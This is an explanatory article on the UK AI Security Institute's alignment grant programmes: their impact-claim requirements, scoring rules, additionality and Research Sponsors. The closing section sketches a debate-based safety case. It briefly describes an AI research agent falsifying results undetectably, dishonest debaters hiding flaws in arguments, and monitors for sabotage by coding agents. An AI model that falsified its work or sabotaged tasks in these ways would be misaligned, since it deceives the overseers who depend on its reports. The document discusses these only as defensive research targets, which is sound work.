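# Government grants for AI alignment research and the impact claims they require

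## What government alignment grants are and who gives them

Government alignment grants are public money given to outside researchers for work on making artificial intelligence do what people intend. The United Kingdom has led this funding since 2024 through its AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Universities, non-profits and independent researchers compete for the grants. Applicants must make an impact claim, a statement of what their work will achieve, for whom and by when.

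Alignment research covers today's AI systems and more capable ones that may follow. A method that works on a current model may fail on a later one that acts with more autonomy. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the AI Security Institute's (AISI) announcement of its largest batch of awards, describes the goal as AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human oversight and control. AISI's *Our priority research areas* splits the problem into how to prevent a system from carrying out dangerous actions even when it attempts them, and how to design a system that doesn't attempt them. The first kind of work builds guards around a model that may be untrustworthy, while the second changes the model itself.

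Some grant holders come from well outside computer science. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, both economists, hold a grant to apply the economics of rules, incentives and information to the control of AI systems. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, holds one for an AI system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another, trained to have as little agency as possible, checks them. Much of the benefit of both projects would come from systems nobody has built yet, so when a funder asks about impact, the researchers have to give a forecast.

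### Grant, gift and contract

In *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), the AI Security Institute (AISI) explains that a grant comes with a funding agreement that sets conditions: reporting against milestones, project deliverables, monitoring and a payment schedule. AISI says this agreement typically distinguishes a grant from both an unrestricted gift and a contract.

A grant falls between an unrestricted gift and a contract. The recipient of a gift decides how to use the money, while a buyer under a contract specifies a service, pays for it and often owns the result. With a grant, the researcher proposes the project and usually keeps the results, but the funder attaches conditions because it is paying for a public purpose. For example, the rules of the AI Safety Institute's first grant programme, set out in *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024), let grantees own the intellectual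 property they create but require them to make every reasonable effort to share the knowledge publicly and to release any software under an open-source licence.

The difference between a grant and a contract matters for impact claims because a grantee writes its own plan, while a contractor works to the buyer's specification. The funder then checks the grantee's progress against that plan, so an applicant may later have to report on a claim it made to win the money.

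These labels are used loosely in practice. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, offers what it calls "gifts or grants" for AI safety work, but its *The Science of Trustworthy AI Research Agenda* (2026) makes each later year's payment depend on progress towards the goals in the team's own proposal, so even a gift can carry conditions. In AISI's largest programme, for-profit companies may receive venture capital in exchange for equity instead of a grant. Terms can also vary among grantees, because the standard agreement published for the programme by DSIT (the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, AISI's parent ministry at the time) applies only to projects the department funds.

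### Output, outcome, impact

Funders distinguish between a project's outputs (what it produces), outcomes (what other people do with those outputs) and impact (the lasting change that follows). A theory of change is the stated chain of steps from outputs to impact.

For example, AISI has funded a project by Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford on optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model's internal numbers during training. Today's optimisers produce strong models, but it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions they will reach. The Stanford team is working with an alternative, Energy Conserving Descent, whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. In principle, a developer could use that distribution to predict where training is likely to end up, and then influence it.

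The project's outputs would be test results at a meaningful scale, with accompanying papers and code. An outcome would be an AI company adopting the optimiser, and the impact would be fewer misaligned models being built. For the outputs to lead to that impact, the method has to work on large models, predictability has to turn into practical control, and companies have to prefer the new optimiser to the ones they know. The approach also depends on aligned solutions being more complex than misaligned ones. AISI's summary describes steering training towards "more complex, aligned solutions rather than simpler, misaligned ones", and this kind of steering would be much less useful if the two didn't differ in that way.

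A research team controls its experiments but has almost no control over whether they eventually make AI safer. The same experiments could support a modest claim ("we will measure whether the optimiser behaves as the theory predicts") or a grand one ("we will make future AI safer"), and both would honestly describe the team's long-run intention. Which claim the applicant has to write depends on the funder's form.

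### AISI's three programmes

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has run three grant programmes. The figures for applications and awards come from its two announcements of winners, the one quoted above and *Strengthening AI Resilience*.

| | Systemic AI Safety Grants | Challenge Fund | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened | 15 October 2024 | 5 March 2025 | 30 July 2025 |
| Size of one grant | up to £200,000 | £50,000 to £200,000 | £50,000 to £1 million |
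| Total money | £8.5 million planned, £4 million of it for phase one | no total on AISI's grants page | £15 million at launch, £27 million by February 2026 |
| Applications | over 300 | no figure on AISI's grants page | over 800 |
| Shortlisted | 82 | no figure | 101 |
| Awards | 20 | no figure | 60 |

The earliest of the three funded "systemic" safety, meaning the protection of hospitals, banks, power grids and other parts of society that are adopting AI. The AI Safety Institute (AISI) distinguished this from "model" safety, meaning work on the models themselves. Alignment falls under model safety, so the scheme was not strictly an alignment programme. AISI announced it on 22 May 2024 in *Systemic AI safety fast grants* (2024), which promised about 20 exploratory grants and a later chance to bid for larger ones. Applications opened that October, and the UK government's *Research programme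 to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely* put phase one at £4 million and the whole fund at £8.5 million, with the rest to follow as further phases launched. Two public funding bodies, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK, ran the peer review, and AISI made the final choice.

The 20 winners received seed funding for about a year's work. Their topics range from AI risk training for union workers to the security of AI agents that operate a computer. *AI and Hard Choices*, an Oxford project by Nick Hawes and Ruth Chang, looks the closest to alignment, because AISI described one strand of the portfolio as improving decision theory so that AI systems make safer and more aligned choices.

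AISI's primary success criteria for phase one included finding promising directions for larger grants in phase two. The AI Security Institute's *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety* also mentioned mitigations that AISI could promote in future phases. When asked in October 2024 how grantees would get phase-two funding, AISI said it would give more information later. It is doubtful that a second phase ever took place. At the end of May 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Grants* page described the application window as closed and the 20 projects as in delivery. Neither that page nor the announcement of the winners mentioned a second phase. These official pages do not support accounts elsewhere that treat phase two as having happened, or explain the remaining £4.5 million.

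The Challenge Fund came next and was open to academic institutions and non-profits in any country from the start. They could propose research on unresolved questions in AI safety and security, and the leading examples given by the AI Security Institute (AISI) were cyber-attacks and misuse. According to Contracts Finder (2025), the government's notice service, proposals outside the priority areas were also welcome. Alignment research could qualify but received no special priority. To keep the process fast, AISI planned two to four weeks for a short expression of interest, about two more for writing the full application, and up to four after that for a decision. A few months in, AISI revised its list of priorities and, having found that budgeting confused applicants, published guidance on costs.

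It is unclear whether the Challenge Fund is still open. AISI's grants page has no closing notice, but this is weak evidence that the fund is open, because in May 2026 the page still advertised a webinar on 12 June 2025.

The Alignment Project is by far the largest of the three and the only one devoted to alignment. AISI launched it with a coalition of governments, companies and charities that initially contributed over £15 million. More partners joined, including OpenAI, which contributed £5.6 million, and the total had reached £27 million by 20 February 2026, when the government announced the first 60 awards. According to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the winning projects were in eight countries and applications came from 42.

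Roughly one applicant in fourteen to the Alignment Project won money, about the same odds as in the Systemic grants, but a larger share were rejected before the final stage. Reviewers of the Systemic grants sent more than a quarter of applications to the final panel, which rejected three out of four. In the Alignment Project, only about one in eight got past the expression of interest, a short form, and well over half of those won funding. *The Alignment Project*, the AI Security Institute's listing on the government grants portal, set the deadline for 10 September 2025 and the first-stage results for 17 September. If AISI kept to those dates, reviewers had a week to assess more than 800 proposals, and a claim has to be easy to grasp when reviewers have so little time.

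AISI also recommended short projects. It suggested four to six months for work it funded directly, though not as a strict limit, and six to 24 months for the Alignment Project in general. Even two years is short for research motivated by concern about how systems more capable than today's will behave. Few grantees can expect to see their impact, in the sense defined above, before the final report is due.

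### Where things stand

The government said in February 2026 that a second round of the Alignment Project would open that summer, and in March the AI Security Institute (AISI) still expected applications to reopen then, according to its site for the fund, *The Alignment Project*. By mid-August, the site said that applications were closed and that AISI was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to run further academic grant programmes. AISI gave no reason and no dates. The same page said that AISI had already awarded over £27 million to over 60 projects, whereas the government had said in February that £27 million was available. If the later wording is exact, the average award was around £450,000.

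AISI's place in government changed between the two notices. Andy Burnham became prime minister on 20 July 2026 and dissolved DSIT, as The Straits Times reported in *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet*. Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* and Verdict's *The fall of DSIT* both report that AISI is moving to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and coordinates policy across Whitehall. In mid-October AISI's homepage still described it as a directorate of DSIT, and the grant agreements still carry DSIT's name. The timing is the only evidence that the reorganisation caused the missing second round.

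AISI as a whole is not short of money. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute on 24 October 2026, and Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) confirms that the Budget four days later included it. The sum is more than four times the funding of the whole Alignment Project. The Treasury tied it to research, technical standards and the testing of new AI systems. It is unclear how much of it, if any, will reach researchers outside AISI.

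### Private money for the same research

Philanthropists funded alignment research long before governments did, and most of the field's grant-seeking habits developed around them. The largest private funder is Coefficient Giving, known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund are also long-standing funders. Schmidt Sciences funds alignment research directly and belongs to the Alignment Project's coalition. The Foresight Institute's smaller *Secure AI Grant* programme awards $4.5 million to $5.5 million a year, typically in grants of $10,000 to over $300,000, and accepts applications from both individuals and organisations. Some newer private funding goes to policy instead of technical work. The Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* call, which closed on 23 October 2026, offered about $10 million for research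 on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer. Astralis expected the first application to take under an hour for anyone who already had an idea.

A researcher with an alignment project can therefore often apply to public funders, private funders, or both. For example, a team trying to prove a theorem about how a weak overseer can check a stronger system might emphasize trustworthy public services and regulators' needs when applying to a government, and the risk of catastrophe when applying to a foundation. If the theorem, timetable and promised products are the same in both applications, the public requirements have added little more than writing time. But if the team also promises the government a prototype it would not otherwise have built, or names a user it would not otherwise have looked for, the requirements have changed its commitments and perhaps its research.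 Some researchers may also read the application form and decide not to apply, an effect that comparing applications would not reveal.

Public requirements may change what applicants claim, or only how they word it. Alignment applicants rarely publish their proposals, so most of the evidence on this has to come from the funders' own documents and from studies of other kinds of research funding.

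## What applicants must state and how the statements are scored

### Which harms count

Every impact claim starts from a harm that the research should reduce. Before anyone applied, AISI decided which harms qualified. Its choices differed in each of its three programmes, so a project could be out of scope for one and a good fit for another.

The Systemic grants were for work on harm to sectors and infrastructure. *Examples of systemic AI safety projects*, from the AI Safety Institute (AISI), gives the clearest example of their scope, using AI-generated misinformation. It includes research into ways to build people's trust in legitimate digital content even while AI output remains unreliable, but excludes fine-tuning a model (training it further on selected examples) so that its statements are more often true. Although both projects address misinformation, AISI sorted them by whether they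 intervene in the model, as most alignment research does, or in the society around it.

For these grants, AISI was open to a range of assumptions about AI over the next two to five years, but less interested in highly advanced capabilities that might take much longer. Many alignment researchers are in the field because of those capabilities, so honestly explaining why their work matters could have hurt their chances.

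The same document includes a specimen problem statement for applicants to learn from. Its subject is people's reliance on chatbots for legal and medical information, and the argument runs roughly like this:

- AI models are spreading through society, and past incidents suggest that relying on them too heavily can cause serious harm.
- Within two to five years, lawyers and doctors will probably base weightier decisions on their suggestions.
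- Public bodies and industry associations don't know how much people use chatbots this way, have no standard measure of appropriate reliance, and lack scenarios for the consequences.
- Existing research doesn't fill these gaps, and other sectors have the same ones.

The specimen statement bases its case for impact on particular organisations lacking particular information they need, and does not promise that fewer patients will come to harm. A reviewer can check that claim, and a researcher can deliver the information. A theorist working on the oversight of future AI systems would struggle to write the same kind of statement, because few people outside AI companies and bodies like AISI are waiting for the results.

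The Challenge Fund had a wider scope. UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute launches Challenge Fund* lists four priority areas: safeguards against misuse, control protocols (arrangements for using a model safely even if it can't be trusted), the alignment of AI's goals and actions with human intentions, and the resilience of society, including systems such as power grids that depend on AI. Research Connect's *AISI Challenge Fund* gives the same four. According to the AI Security Institute's *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund*, AISI rewrote the priority areas after three months and more than a hundred applications to match its own research agenda more closely, which gave later applicants good reason to read that agenda before applying.

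The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* sets out two questions for the fund to answer, both about AI actions that pose "risks to our collective security". It sets no time horizon for these risks, which removes the main obstacle that alignment researchers faced with the Systemic grants. It also doesn't define "collective security". On a natural reading, the phrase covers an AI system that sabotages a power station but not one that gives a single user bad advice.

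The AI Security Institute (AISI) seems to have read it more loosely than that. One applicant asked whether a project could address several alignment problems, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). AISI said yes, as long as the scope was clear, and did not question whether sycophancy threatens collective security. It also allowed work on data privacy and on software and hardware security if the applicant could link it to AI safety and security risks. Work on vision models qualified if the applicant could show relevance and potential impact for AI safety, and work on new threats qualified if it was relevant and the applicant could show "potential impact or usefulness".

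These answers widen the scope, but each extension requires an impact claim. A team proposing to study privacy must first show how its work relates to AI safety, while a team studying oversight of a language model can more or less take its relevance for granted. Applicants have to explain more about a project's purpose the further it is from the centre of the field, and AISI was actively seeking applications from people far outside the field.

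### The expression of interest

Applicants to the Alignment Project first confirmed that their organisation was eligible, then filled in the expression of interest (EOI). Apart from names, addresses and registration numbers, the AI Security Institute asked for the following.

| Field | Limit | What the applicant writes | Does it ask for impact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant research outputs | five items | earlier papers, patents or products | no |
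| Project title | one or two sentences | a description of the research | no |
| Problem statement | 500 words | the problem, its importance, the solution, its novelty | partly |
| Research priorities area | one choice | the area that fits best | no |
| Deliverables and timeline | 500 words | what the project will produce and when | no, only outputs |
| Budget narrative | 200 words | the rough cost and a justification | no |
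| Additional information | none stated | anything else | only if the applicant chooses |

None of the fields is for impact. The closest is one of four optional prompts under the problem statement, about why the problem is important and relevant to the research priorities. An applicant can answer it in full without saying what the project would change. A six-month project on deception by AI systems, for example, may make no difference even if deception is one of the most important problems in the world.

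In the deliverables field, applicants list outputs, such as a paper in month eight and code in month ten. The field's description doesn't require them to say who would read the paper or run the code. An applicant who only followed the prompts would therefore describe an important problem and a set of outputs without explaining how the outputs help with the problem.

AISI scored the pathway to impact even though the expression of interest (EOI) had no field for it, so an applicant who left it out would have been at a disadvantage. AISI told applicants to address each of its five assessment criteria clearly in the EOI, and the fourth criterion includes the pathway. Applicants had to notice this and describe their pathway in a field meant for something else.

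The three main fields allowed 1,200 words in total, and the online portal blocked anything longer. AISI listed 16 separate points under its five criteria, so an applicant who covered them all in those fields had an average of 75 words for each. Each sentence about who would use the results left less room to describe the method. This was a small loss for applicants working on an established topic, but a larger one for an economist or mathematician who also had to explain an unfamiliar approach to reviewers from another field.

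### Five criteria and a rule that all must be passed

In condensed form, the AI Security Institute assessed EOIs on these points:

1. Relevance: the project fits the fund's objectives, the applicant defines the problem well, and the work advances the research priorities, fills a gap in knowledge or gives policymakers and practitioners something to act on.
2. Feasibility: the objectives, methods and expected outcomes are clear, the plan is realistic for the time and money, and the applicant has considered the risks.
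3. Innovation: the project brings in new approaches or perspectives and does more than improve existing work incrementally. AISI encourages collaboration across disciplines or sectors where it increases the impact of the research.
4. Actionability: the project has tangible outputs, a pathway to impact, and some connection to what industry or regulators need.
5. Team: the researchers have the expertise and track record to deliver, the roles are clear, and the budget is reasonable.

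The first four of these criteria are older than the Alignment Project. In 2024 the AI Safety Institute (AISI) told applicants for its Systemic grants that successful proposals would be "innovative, relevant, feasible, and actionable". "Actionable" had an obvious meaning in that programme, since *Systemic Safety Grants* (2024) gave priority to "concrete, actionable approaches" and described new technical tools that governments could rapidly take up. A hospital regulator, for example, can act on a method for monitoring chatbots. A year later AISI used the same word to judge work in learning theory and pure mathematics, where it is much less obvious who would act, or on what.

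Under the actionability criterion, AISI wanted each proposal to explain how its results would reach people outside the project, through dissemination, sharing with key stakeholders "and/or" practical use. Because of the "and/or", a plan to publish the findings might be enough for these applicants. The requirement about industry and regulators is weaker still, since AISI asked applicants only to give it "consideration". On a lenient reading, almost any competent researcher could satisfy the criterion in two sentences. But when someone asked how AISI would make sure that outputs were practical for regulators and developers, AISI pointed to this same criterion and described it as calling for outputs that are "clear, tangible, and relevant to real-world needs". A journal article about a theorem might not meet that description.

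Take a team that wants to prove when a weak overseer can reliably check a stronger AI system. It could write any of these (invented) pathways:

- "We will publish the proofs and present them at two conferences."
- "We will also test the theorem's assumptions on a current model and give AISI's researchers the code."
- "Leading AI companies will adopt our method to oversee their most advanced systems."

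The first requires no extra work from the team, since it would publish anyway. The second commits the team to an experiment it might not otherwise have run, so the criterion has changed the research. The third is a forecast of what other people will do, which the team can't control. All three fit AISI's wording. AISI hasn't published model answers for this criterion or the score at which a proposal passes, so a cautious applicant has some reason to choose the second or third, and so to do more work or promise more.

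How much this matters depends on how the AI Security Institute (AISI) combined the scores. In answer to a question about the criteria, AISI wrote that applications "must pass all criteria to be successful". Many funders add up the scores instead, and the two methods can produce opposite results. Suppose, hypothetically, that reviewers score each criterion from 1 to 5 and that 3 is a pass.

| Proposal | Relevance | Feasibility | Innovation | Actionability | Team | Total | Passes all five? |
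|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: brilliant theory, no pathway to impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 21 | no |
| B: adequate in every respect | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 15 | yes |
| C: proposal A with an adequate pathway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 23 | yes |

A beats B by six points if the funder adds up the scores, but if every criterion must score at least 3, A fails and B passes. Under that minimum, a theorist can't make up for a weak pathway to impact with originality. A fails even though it already has the highest possible score for innovation.

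Proposal C shows how a sensible theorist would respond. It differs from A only in having a good enough pathway; the science is the same. Raising the actionability score from 1 to 3 takes the proposal from certain rejection to the top of the table, while raising it from 3 to 5 would add only two points to a total that is already the highest. The rule therefore gives applicants a strong incentive to write an acceptable impact claim and a much weaker one to write an excellent claim. If most theorists respond this way, the requirement will lead many of them to write competent paragraphs about impact but few to change their research plans.

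Uncertainty about the pass mark makes the incentive stronger. Suppose a proposal has a 90% chance of passing each of four criteria and a 50% chance of passing the fifth, actionability, and that these chances are independent. It passes all five about 33% of the time. Raising the chance on innovation from 90% to 100% increases this to 36%, but raising the chance on actionability from 50% to 90% increases it to 59%. Applicants nearly always gain most from an extra hour of work on their weakest criterion, which for theorists will often be actionability.

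All of this assumes that AISI applied the rule as written, which is not certain. In the same document, AISI also said that it evaluates EOIs "holistically", and a holistic reviewer can forgive a weak pathway in an otherwise excellent proposal. Both statements could be true if reviewers used overall judgement to choose the shortlist and required a pass on every criterion before making an award, or if the pass mark was so low that only hopeless proposals fell below it. Other funders in the coalition could also score proposals by their own criteria.

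Some evidence suggests that theorists could meet the actionability requirement. The AI Security Institute (AISI) said it had no preference between theoretical and empirical studies, and the 60 winners include mathematicians, learning theorists and economists, who must have met the requirement if it was enforced. But nobody outside AISI knows how many theorists failed, or on which criterion, so we can't tell from the list of winners whether the requirement was equally hard for everyone to meet.

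### Where the rejections happened

The Alignment Project rejected most applicants at the first stage, a short expression of interest. By the AI Security Institute's totals, about 13% of applications passed that stage and 59% of the shortlist won funding, so about 700 were rejected at the first stage and 41 later. About 94% of rejections therefore came before the institute asked for a full research proposal, though some of the 700 may have failed eligibility checks instead. Most applicants could explain their pathway to impact only in the short form.

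Unsuccessful applicants received no individual feedback either. They learned only that they hadn't been shortlisted, so a mathematician couldn't tell whether AISI had rejected the proposal for a thin pathway to impact or for a dull idea. Applicants could revise and resubmit in later rounds, but they would have had to guess what to revise. The 101 shortlisted teams, by contrast, got expert help with their proposals from AISI's Research Sponsors.

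The AI Security Institute (AISI) had planned to shortlist EOIs by how likely they were to win funding, so a high success rate among shortlisted proposals was to be expected. The 59% rate is therefore not evidence that the final assessment was lenient. The rate also depended on the coalition's budget, which nearly doubled before AISI announced the winners. At the average award, the original £15 million would have funded roughly 33 projects, or a third of the shortlist.

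A smaller share of the Systemic grants' rejections, about 78%, came in the first stage, which also had more reviewers. The AI Security Institute used over 150 external reviewers for the first cut of some 300 applications. UKRI's *Systemic AI Safety Grants Programme* (2024), a call for reviewers from the UK's umbrella body for public research funding, asked each of them for about three hours. If they all gave that much, each application got around an hour and a half of reading, or half an hour from each of three people. An expert panel chaired by Siân John, chief technology officer of the cybersecurity company NCC Group, then judged the remaining applications on merit and potential impact.

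AISI's Research Sponsors reviewed the EOIs for the Alignment Project. This helps theorists, because an alignment specialist can often see why a result would be useful even when the applicant explains it badly, while a general reviewer depends more on the applicant's account. But AISI allowed only a week for the review, and giving each EOI an hour of reading in that time would have required 20 people working on nothing else.

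The AI Safety Institute (AISI) also reserved the right to use partial randomisation when shortlisting for the Systemic grants, though it is unclear whether it did. Funders who do this usually accept the clear winners and reject the clear failures on merit, then draw lots among the proposals in between. A lottery would make impact claims a little less important, because a slightly better claim could no longer decide between two proposals in the middle group. AISI's published process for the Alignment Project does not include a lottery.

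### Research that would not happen otherwise

The AI Security Institute's call for applications, *AISI Challenge Fund* (2025), asks for clear pathways to impact. It also asks for research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding", a requirement funders call additionality.

The reasoning behind it is sound. If a foundation would have paid for a project anyway, a government grant for the same project adds no research. It only frees the foundation's money for something else, which may or may not be useful. The grant's benefit to the public is the difference between the world with the grant and the world without it. If a project has value V and would go ahead without the grant with probability q, the grant adds (1 − q) × V on average.

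Suppose a well-known laboratory proposes a project worth 100 units and has an 80% chance of finding the money elsewhere. The grant adds an expected 20 units. A little-known team proposes a project worth 40 units and has a 10% chance of finding other money, so a grant to that team adds an expected 36. A funder that takes additionality seriously should back the little-known team, even though the laboratory's project is worth more.

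Additionality is in tension with the usual emphasis on a strong team, because a good track record is evidence both that researchers will deliver and that somebody else would fund them. Applicants who have to show both must argue that they are excellent but could not raise £200,000 elsewhere. This is awkward for the groups that reviewers tend to trust most, though there are honest ways to argue it. The topic may be unfashionable, or the work may need AISI's own expertise.

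The claim that a project "would not otherwise occur" is also very hard to check. Once AISI funds a project, nobody can observe what would have happened without the money. The applicant knows more than AISI does about other offers and fallback plans, and has a reason to play them down. Even an honest applicant's situation is usually messier than the wording of the call allows for. Without the grant, the project might start a year later, or with one researcher instead of three, or as a doctoral student's side project. The applicant must either complicate the claim with these details or overstate it by saying the project will not happen without the grant, and most people who want the money will presumably overstate it.

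Rejected applicants provide rare evidence of what happens without the grant. If they do the research anyway, their claim that it would be impossible without the grant was wrong. AISI made this more likely by encouraging unsuccessful Challenge Fund applicants to take their projects to the Alignment Project. Anyone who won funding there would have carried out research they had described as impossible without a Challenge Fund grant. They may have been sincere, since the Alignment Project didn't exist when the Challenge Fund opened.

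For the Alignment Project, the AI Security Institute (AISI) asked applicants to justify, in the 200-word budget narrative, why their organisation needed the project's financial help to carry out the research. This is a milder requirement than stating that the research wouldn't otherwise occur, which the guidance doesn't ask for. It is also easier to meet truthfully, because a team can need help without being sure that nobody else would provide it. Applicants could combine the grant with money from other sources as long as they declared it. AISI can verify a declared co-funder, and this is better evidence about additionality than any claim the applicant could make about what would happen without the grant.

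One aim of the Systemic grants was to fund groups that the AI Safety Institute knew little about or had so far underestimated. Such groups are less likely to have another funder, so choosing them raises additionality, and nobody has to guess what would have happened otherwise. The drawback is that the funder has to judge people it doesn't know.

### Immediate and long-term impact

Alignment researchers who work on future systems have reason to worry that these requirements favour projects with immediate impact. Someone asked the AI Security Institute how its selection board would weigh such projects against those with longer-term, transformative effects. The institute answered that it would consider both and had "no inclination" towards either. Elsewhere in the same document, it answered a question about which criteria tended to decide the shortlist. It said the proposals most likely to get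 through clearly showed relevance, feasibility and practical impact, and were also technically sound and novel.

The two answers are consistent, because practical impact needn't be immediate. A method for overseeing AI systems that arrive in ten years could be extremely practical then. But the word "clearly" is harder to satisfy with long-term work, because reviewers can only reward impact that an applicant demonstrates, and near-term impact is much easier to demonstrate.

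A reviewer might have to compare two proposals. One team will build a monitor that catches sabotage by AI coding agents. The team can name the companies that run such agents today and test the monitor on current models within six months. The other team will try to prove that a certain training method produces honest answers even from systems more capable than their human judges. For that to help anyone, the proof has to succeed, its assumptions have to hold for real systems, and developers have to use the method. If each of these steps has a 50% chance, the theory has a 12.5% chance of being useful. If the monitor has an 80% chance but the theory would be ten times as valuable, the theory still has the higher expected value, at 1.25 against 0.8. But a reviewer who asks which proposal shows its practical impact more clearly will choose the monitor.

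Such a reviewer might care as much about results in 2036 as about results next year and still give the theory a lower score, because the applicant can't show the steps in between. The theory would also score lower on feasibility, since a realistic plan with defined outcomes is easier to write for a monitor than for a proof that may not exist. Of the qualities on AISI's list, only novelty seems likely to help the theory.

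Some evidence suggests the tilt is modest. The AI Security Institute listed its priority research questions roughly from most theoretical to most empirical and welcomed projects on problems it hadn't listed, which suggests it wanted more than quick results. It also awarded a grant to LawZero for work it described as groundwork for aligning superintelligent systems. Scientists reading the EOIs may have given long-term projects credit for the potential size of their impact as well as for the clarity of the pathway.

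The two answers also apply to different stages. AISI's statement of neutrality was about the selection board, which met after shortlisting. Its remark about practical impact was about the shortlisting itself, where nearly all the rejections happened. Even a neutral board could therefore have been choosing from proposals already weighted towards near-term work. Shortlisting rates for long-term and short-term projects would show whether this happened, but AISI's published totals combine all 800 applications.

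## When the funder's staff help rewrite the plan

Every team on the Alignment Project's shortlist had help from the funder, the AI Security Institute (AISI), before submitting a full proposal. When AISI announced the winners, it wrote that shortlisted applicants had worked with its team to "sharpen their theory of change, execution plan and budgets". AISI's staff therefore helped shape the impact claims in the 60 winning proposals.

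### The Research Sponsor

The AI Security Institute (AISI) assigned each shortlisted team a Research Sponsor, an expert matched to the proposal's subject, and the two sides agreed how often to meet. Under AISI's timetable, they had four weeks between the shortlisting results in mid-September 2025 and the 15 October deadline for full applications, though AISI told applicants elsewhere that revision typically took three. The Challenge Fund had the same step, which AISI expected to take about two weeks.

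In that time the team had to turn a short form into a full research proposal with a project plan and a detailed budget. According to the AI Security Institute, the Sponsor could help clarify the scope and objectives, comment on the method, risks and feasibility, and fit the budget to the research. Finally, the Sponsor checked that the application met the fund's standards. Some revisions were clerical. For example, a team that had named a doctoral student without an employment contract as its lead had to put an employed colleague in charge.

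This list of duties, published before anyone applied, doesn't mention impact, but the announcement of the winners put the theory of change first. Perhaps the Sponsors found impact to be the weakest part of many proposals, which wouldn't be surprising, since the first form had no field for it. Or perhaps "theory of change" was the announcement's name for what the earlier list called objectives.

Sponsors had no vote on the result. A separate panel assessed the full applications, and a selection board made the funding decisions. AISI said it kept Sponsors off the panel to avoid "advocacy bias". Someone who has spent a month improving a proposal will probably want it to win, and may be too generous in judging the parts they suggested. AISI also didn't allow Sponsors to tell applicants the outcome.

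This separation protects against favouritism towards a team, but the Sponsor's ideas stay in the proposal. If a Sponsor persuades a mathematician to add an experiment, the panel will read the experiment as part of the mathematician's plan. Sponsors had also reviewed the expressions of interest, so the people who coached the shortlisted teams came from the group that had helped choose those teams.

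### Safety cases as a theory of change

The AI Security Institute (AISI) hasn't published the advice its Sponsors gave. The best guide to what they considered a good theory of change is the research agenda of AISI's alignment team, since AISI advertised that team's help in "shaping projects" as a benefit of applying. In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Jacob Pfau describes the team as working on safety cases and funding alignment research.

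A safety case is an organised argument for why a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. The British nuclear industry formally adopted the idea in 1965, and makers of aircraft and cars use it too. The argument starts with one large claim, such as "this AI system will not sabotage the research we give it", which its writers divide into smaller claims until somebody could produce evidence for each one.

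In its *Alignment Team: Research Agenda* (2025), UK AISI proposed using safety cases to decide what research to fund. The team takes a promising alignment method and sketches the safety case that a developer might one day make for a system trained with it. It then turns the claims that still lack evidence into research problems and looks for specialists to solve them, including people who have never worked on alignment. UK AISI argued that without such a sketch, researchers tend to choose problems that are theoretically appealing or easy to test, and neglect others that matter more.

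This approach makes an impact claim much easier to write. A mathematician who has to explain how a theorem leads to safer AI needs to know about training methods and AI companies, among other things. If AISI has already written that argument, the mathematician only has to show which gap in it the theorem would fill.

### A worked example

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) imagine an AI company that uses an AI agent to do its research. The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, leave it to work for about 12 hours, receive something like a research paper, and then reset the datacentre. Each run replaces one to two weeks of human work. The main risk is that the agent falsifies its results in ways people can't detect.

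To prevent this, the company trains the agent through debate. Two AI systems argue about an answer, a judge decides who won, and the company rewards them accordingly. The judge is a human or a model that imitates human judgement. If honesty is the best strategy in this game, training should make the systems honest.

The safety case requires four claims to be true. Here, ε′ is the agent's error rate after training, and ε is the slightly higher rate the company can tolerate in use.

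| Claim | Main support | State of the evidence in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as possible | proof that the agent did not avoid good strategies during training | a major gap; no robust method known |
| 2. An agent that plays this well is wrong in at most a fraction ε′ of cases | proofs about the debate rules, and tests of the judges | partial; one evidence box left blank |
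| 3. The error rate stays below ε once the agent is in use | continued training during use | a simple argument, if the company sets the training up correctly |
| 4. Errors at that rate cannot cause unacceptable harm | the isolated datacentre and its regular resets | plausible for this limited use, but not for high-stakes ones |

A theorist could contribute to claim 2. People can't check the agent's answers directly, so the standard of comparison for debate is an imaginary procedure, M, that would write out every possible argument and counterargument and show them all to judges. M would take far too much work to run. Claim 2 holds if debate gives nearly the same answers as M, and if M's answers are still mostly true after small disturbances.

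The main known obstacle to matching M is that a dishonest debater can make a long argument containing a flaw that neither side can find with a realistic amount of computing. In older versions of debate, the dishonest argument wins if the opponent can't identify the flaw. The sketch builds on a newer version, prover-estimator debate, in which one side divides its argument into smaller claims and the other gives each a probability. The second side can then express doubt without finding the exact mistake. The safety case would include a proof that this version approximates M.

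The other half of claim 2 requires stability, meaning that small changes in these probabilities don't change the final answer. Buhl and colleagues didn't know how to show this and left the evidence box blank. UK AISI also lists this gap among its open problems. In some theoretical settings, mathematicians have shown how to turn an unstable computation into a stable one, and the team wants similar theorems for arguments in ordinary language.

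Suppose a complexity theorist, someone who studies how much computation different problems need, applies for a grant to prove such a theorem. In her first draft, she writes that the work will "advance the theory of reliable computation and contribute to safe AI". After a few weeks with a Sponsor who knows the sketch, she writes instead that the theorem "would show when debate gives the right answer even if the debaters' probabilities are slightly off". She plans to do the same mathematics, but a reviewer can now check whether it would be useful.

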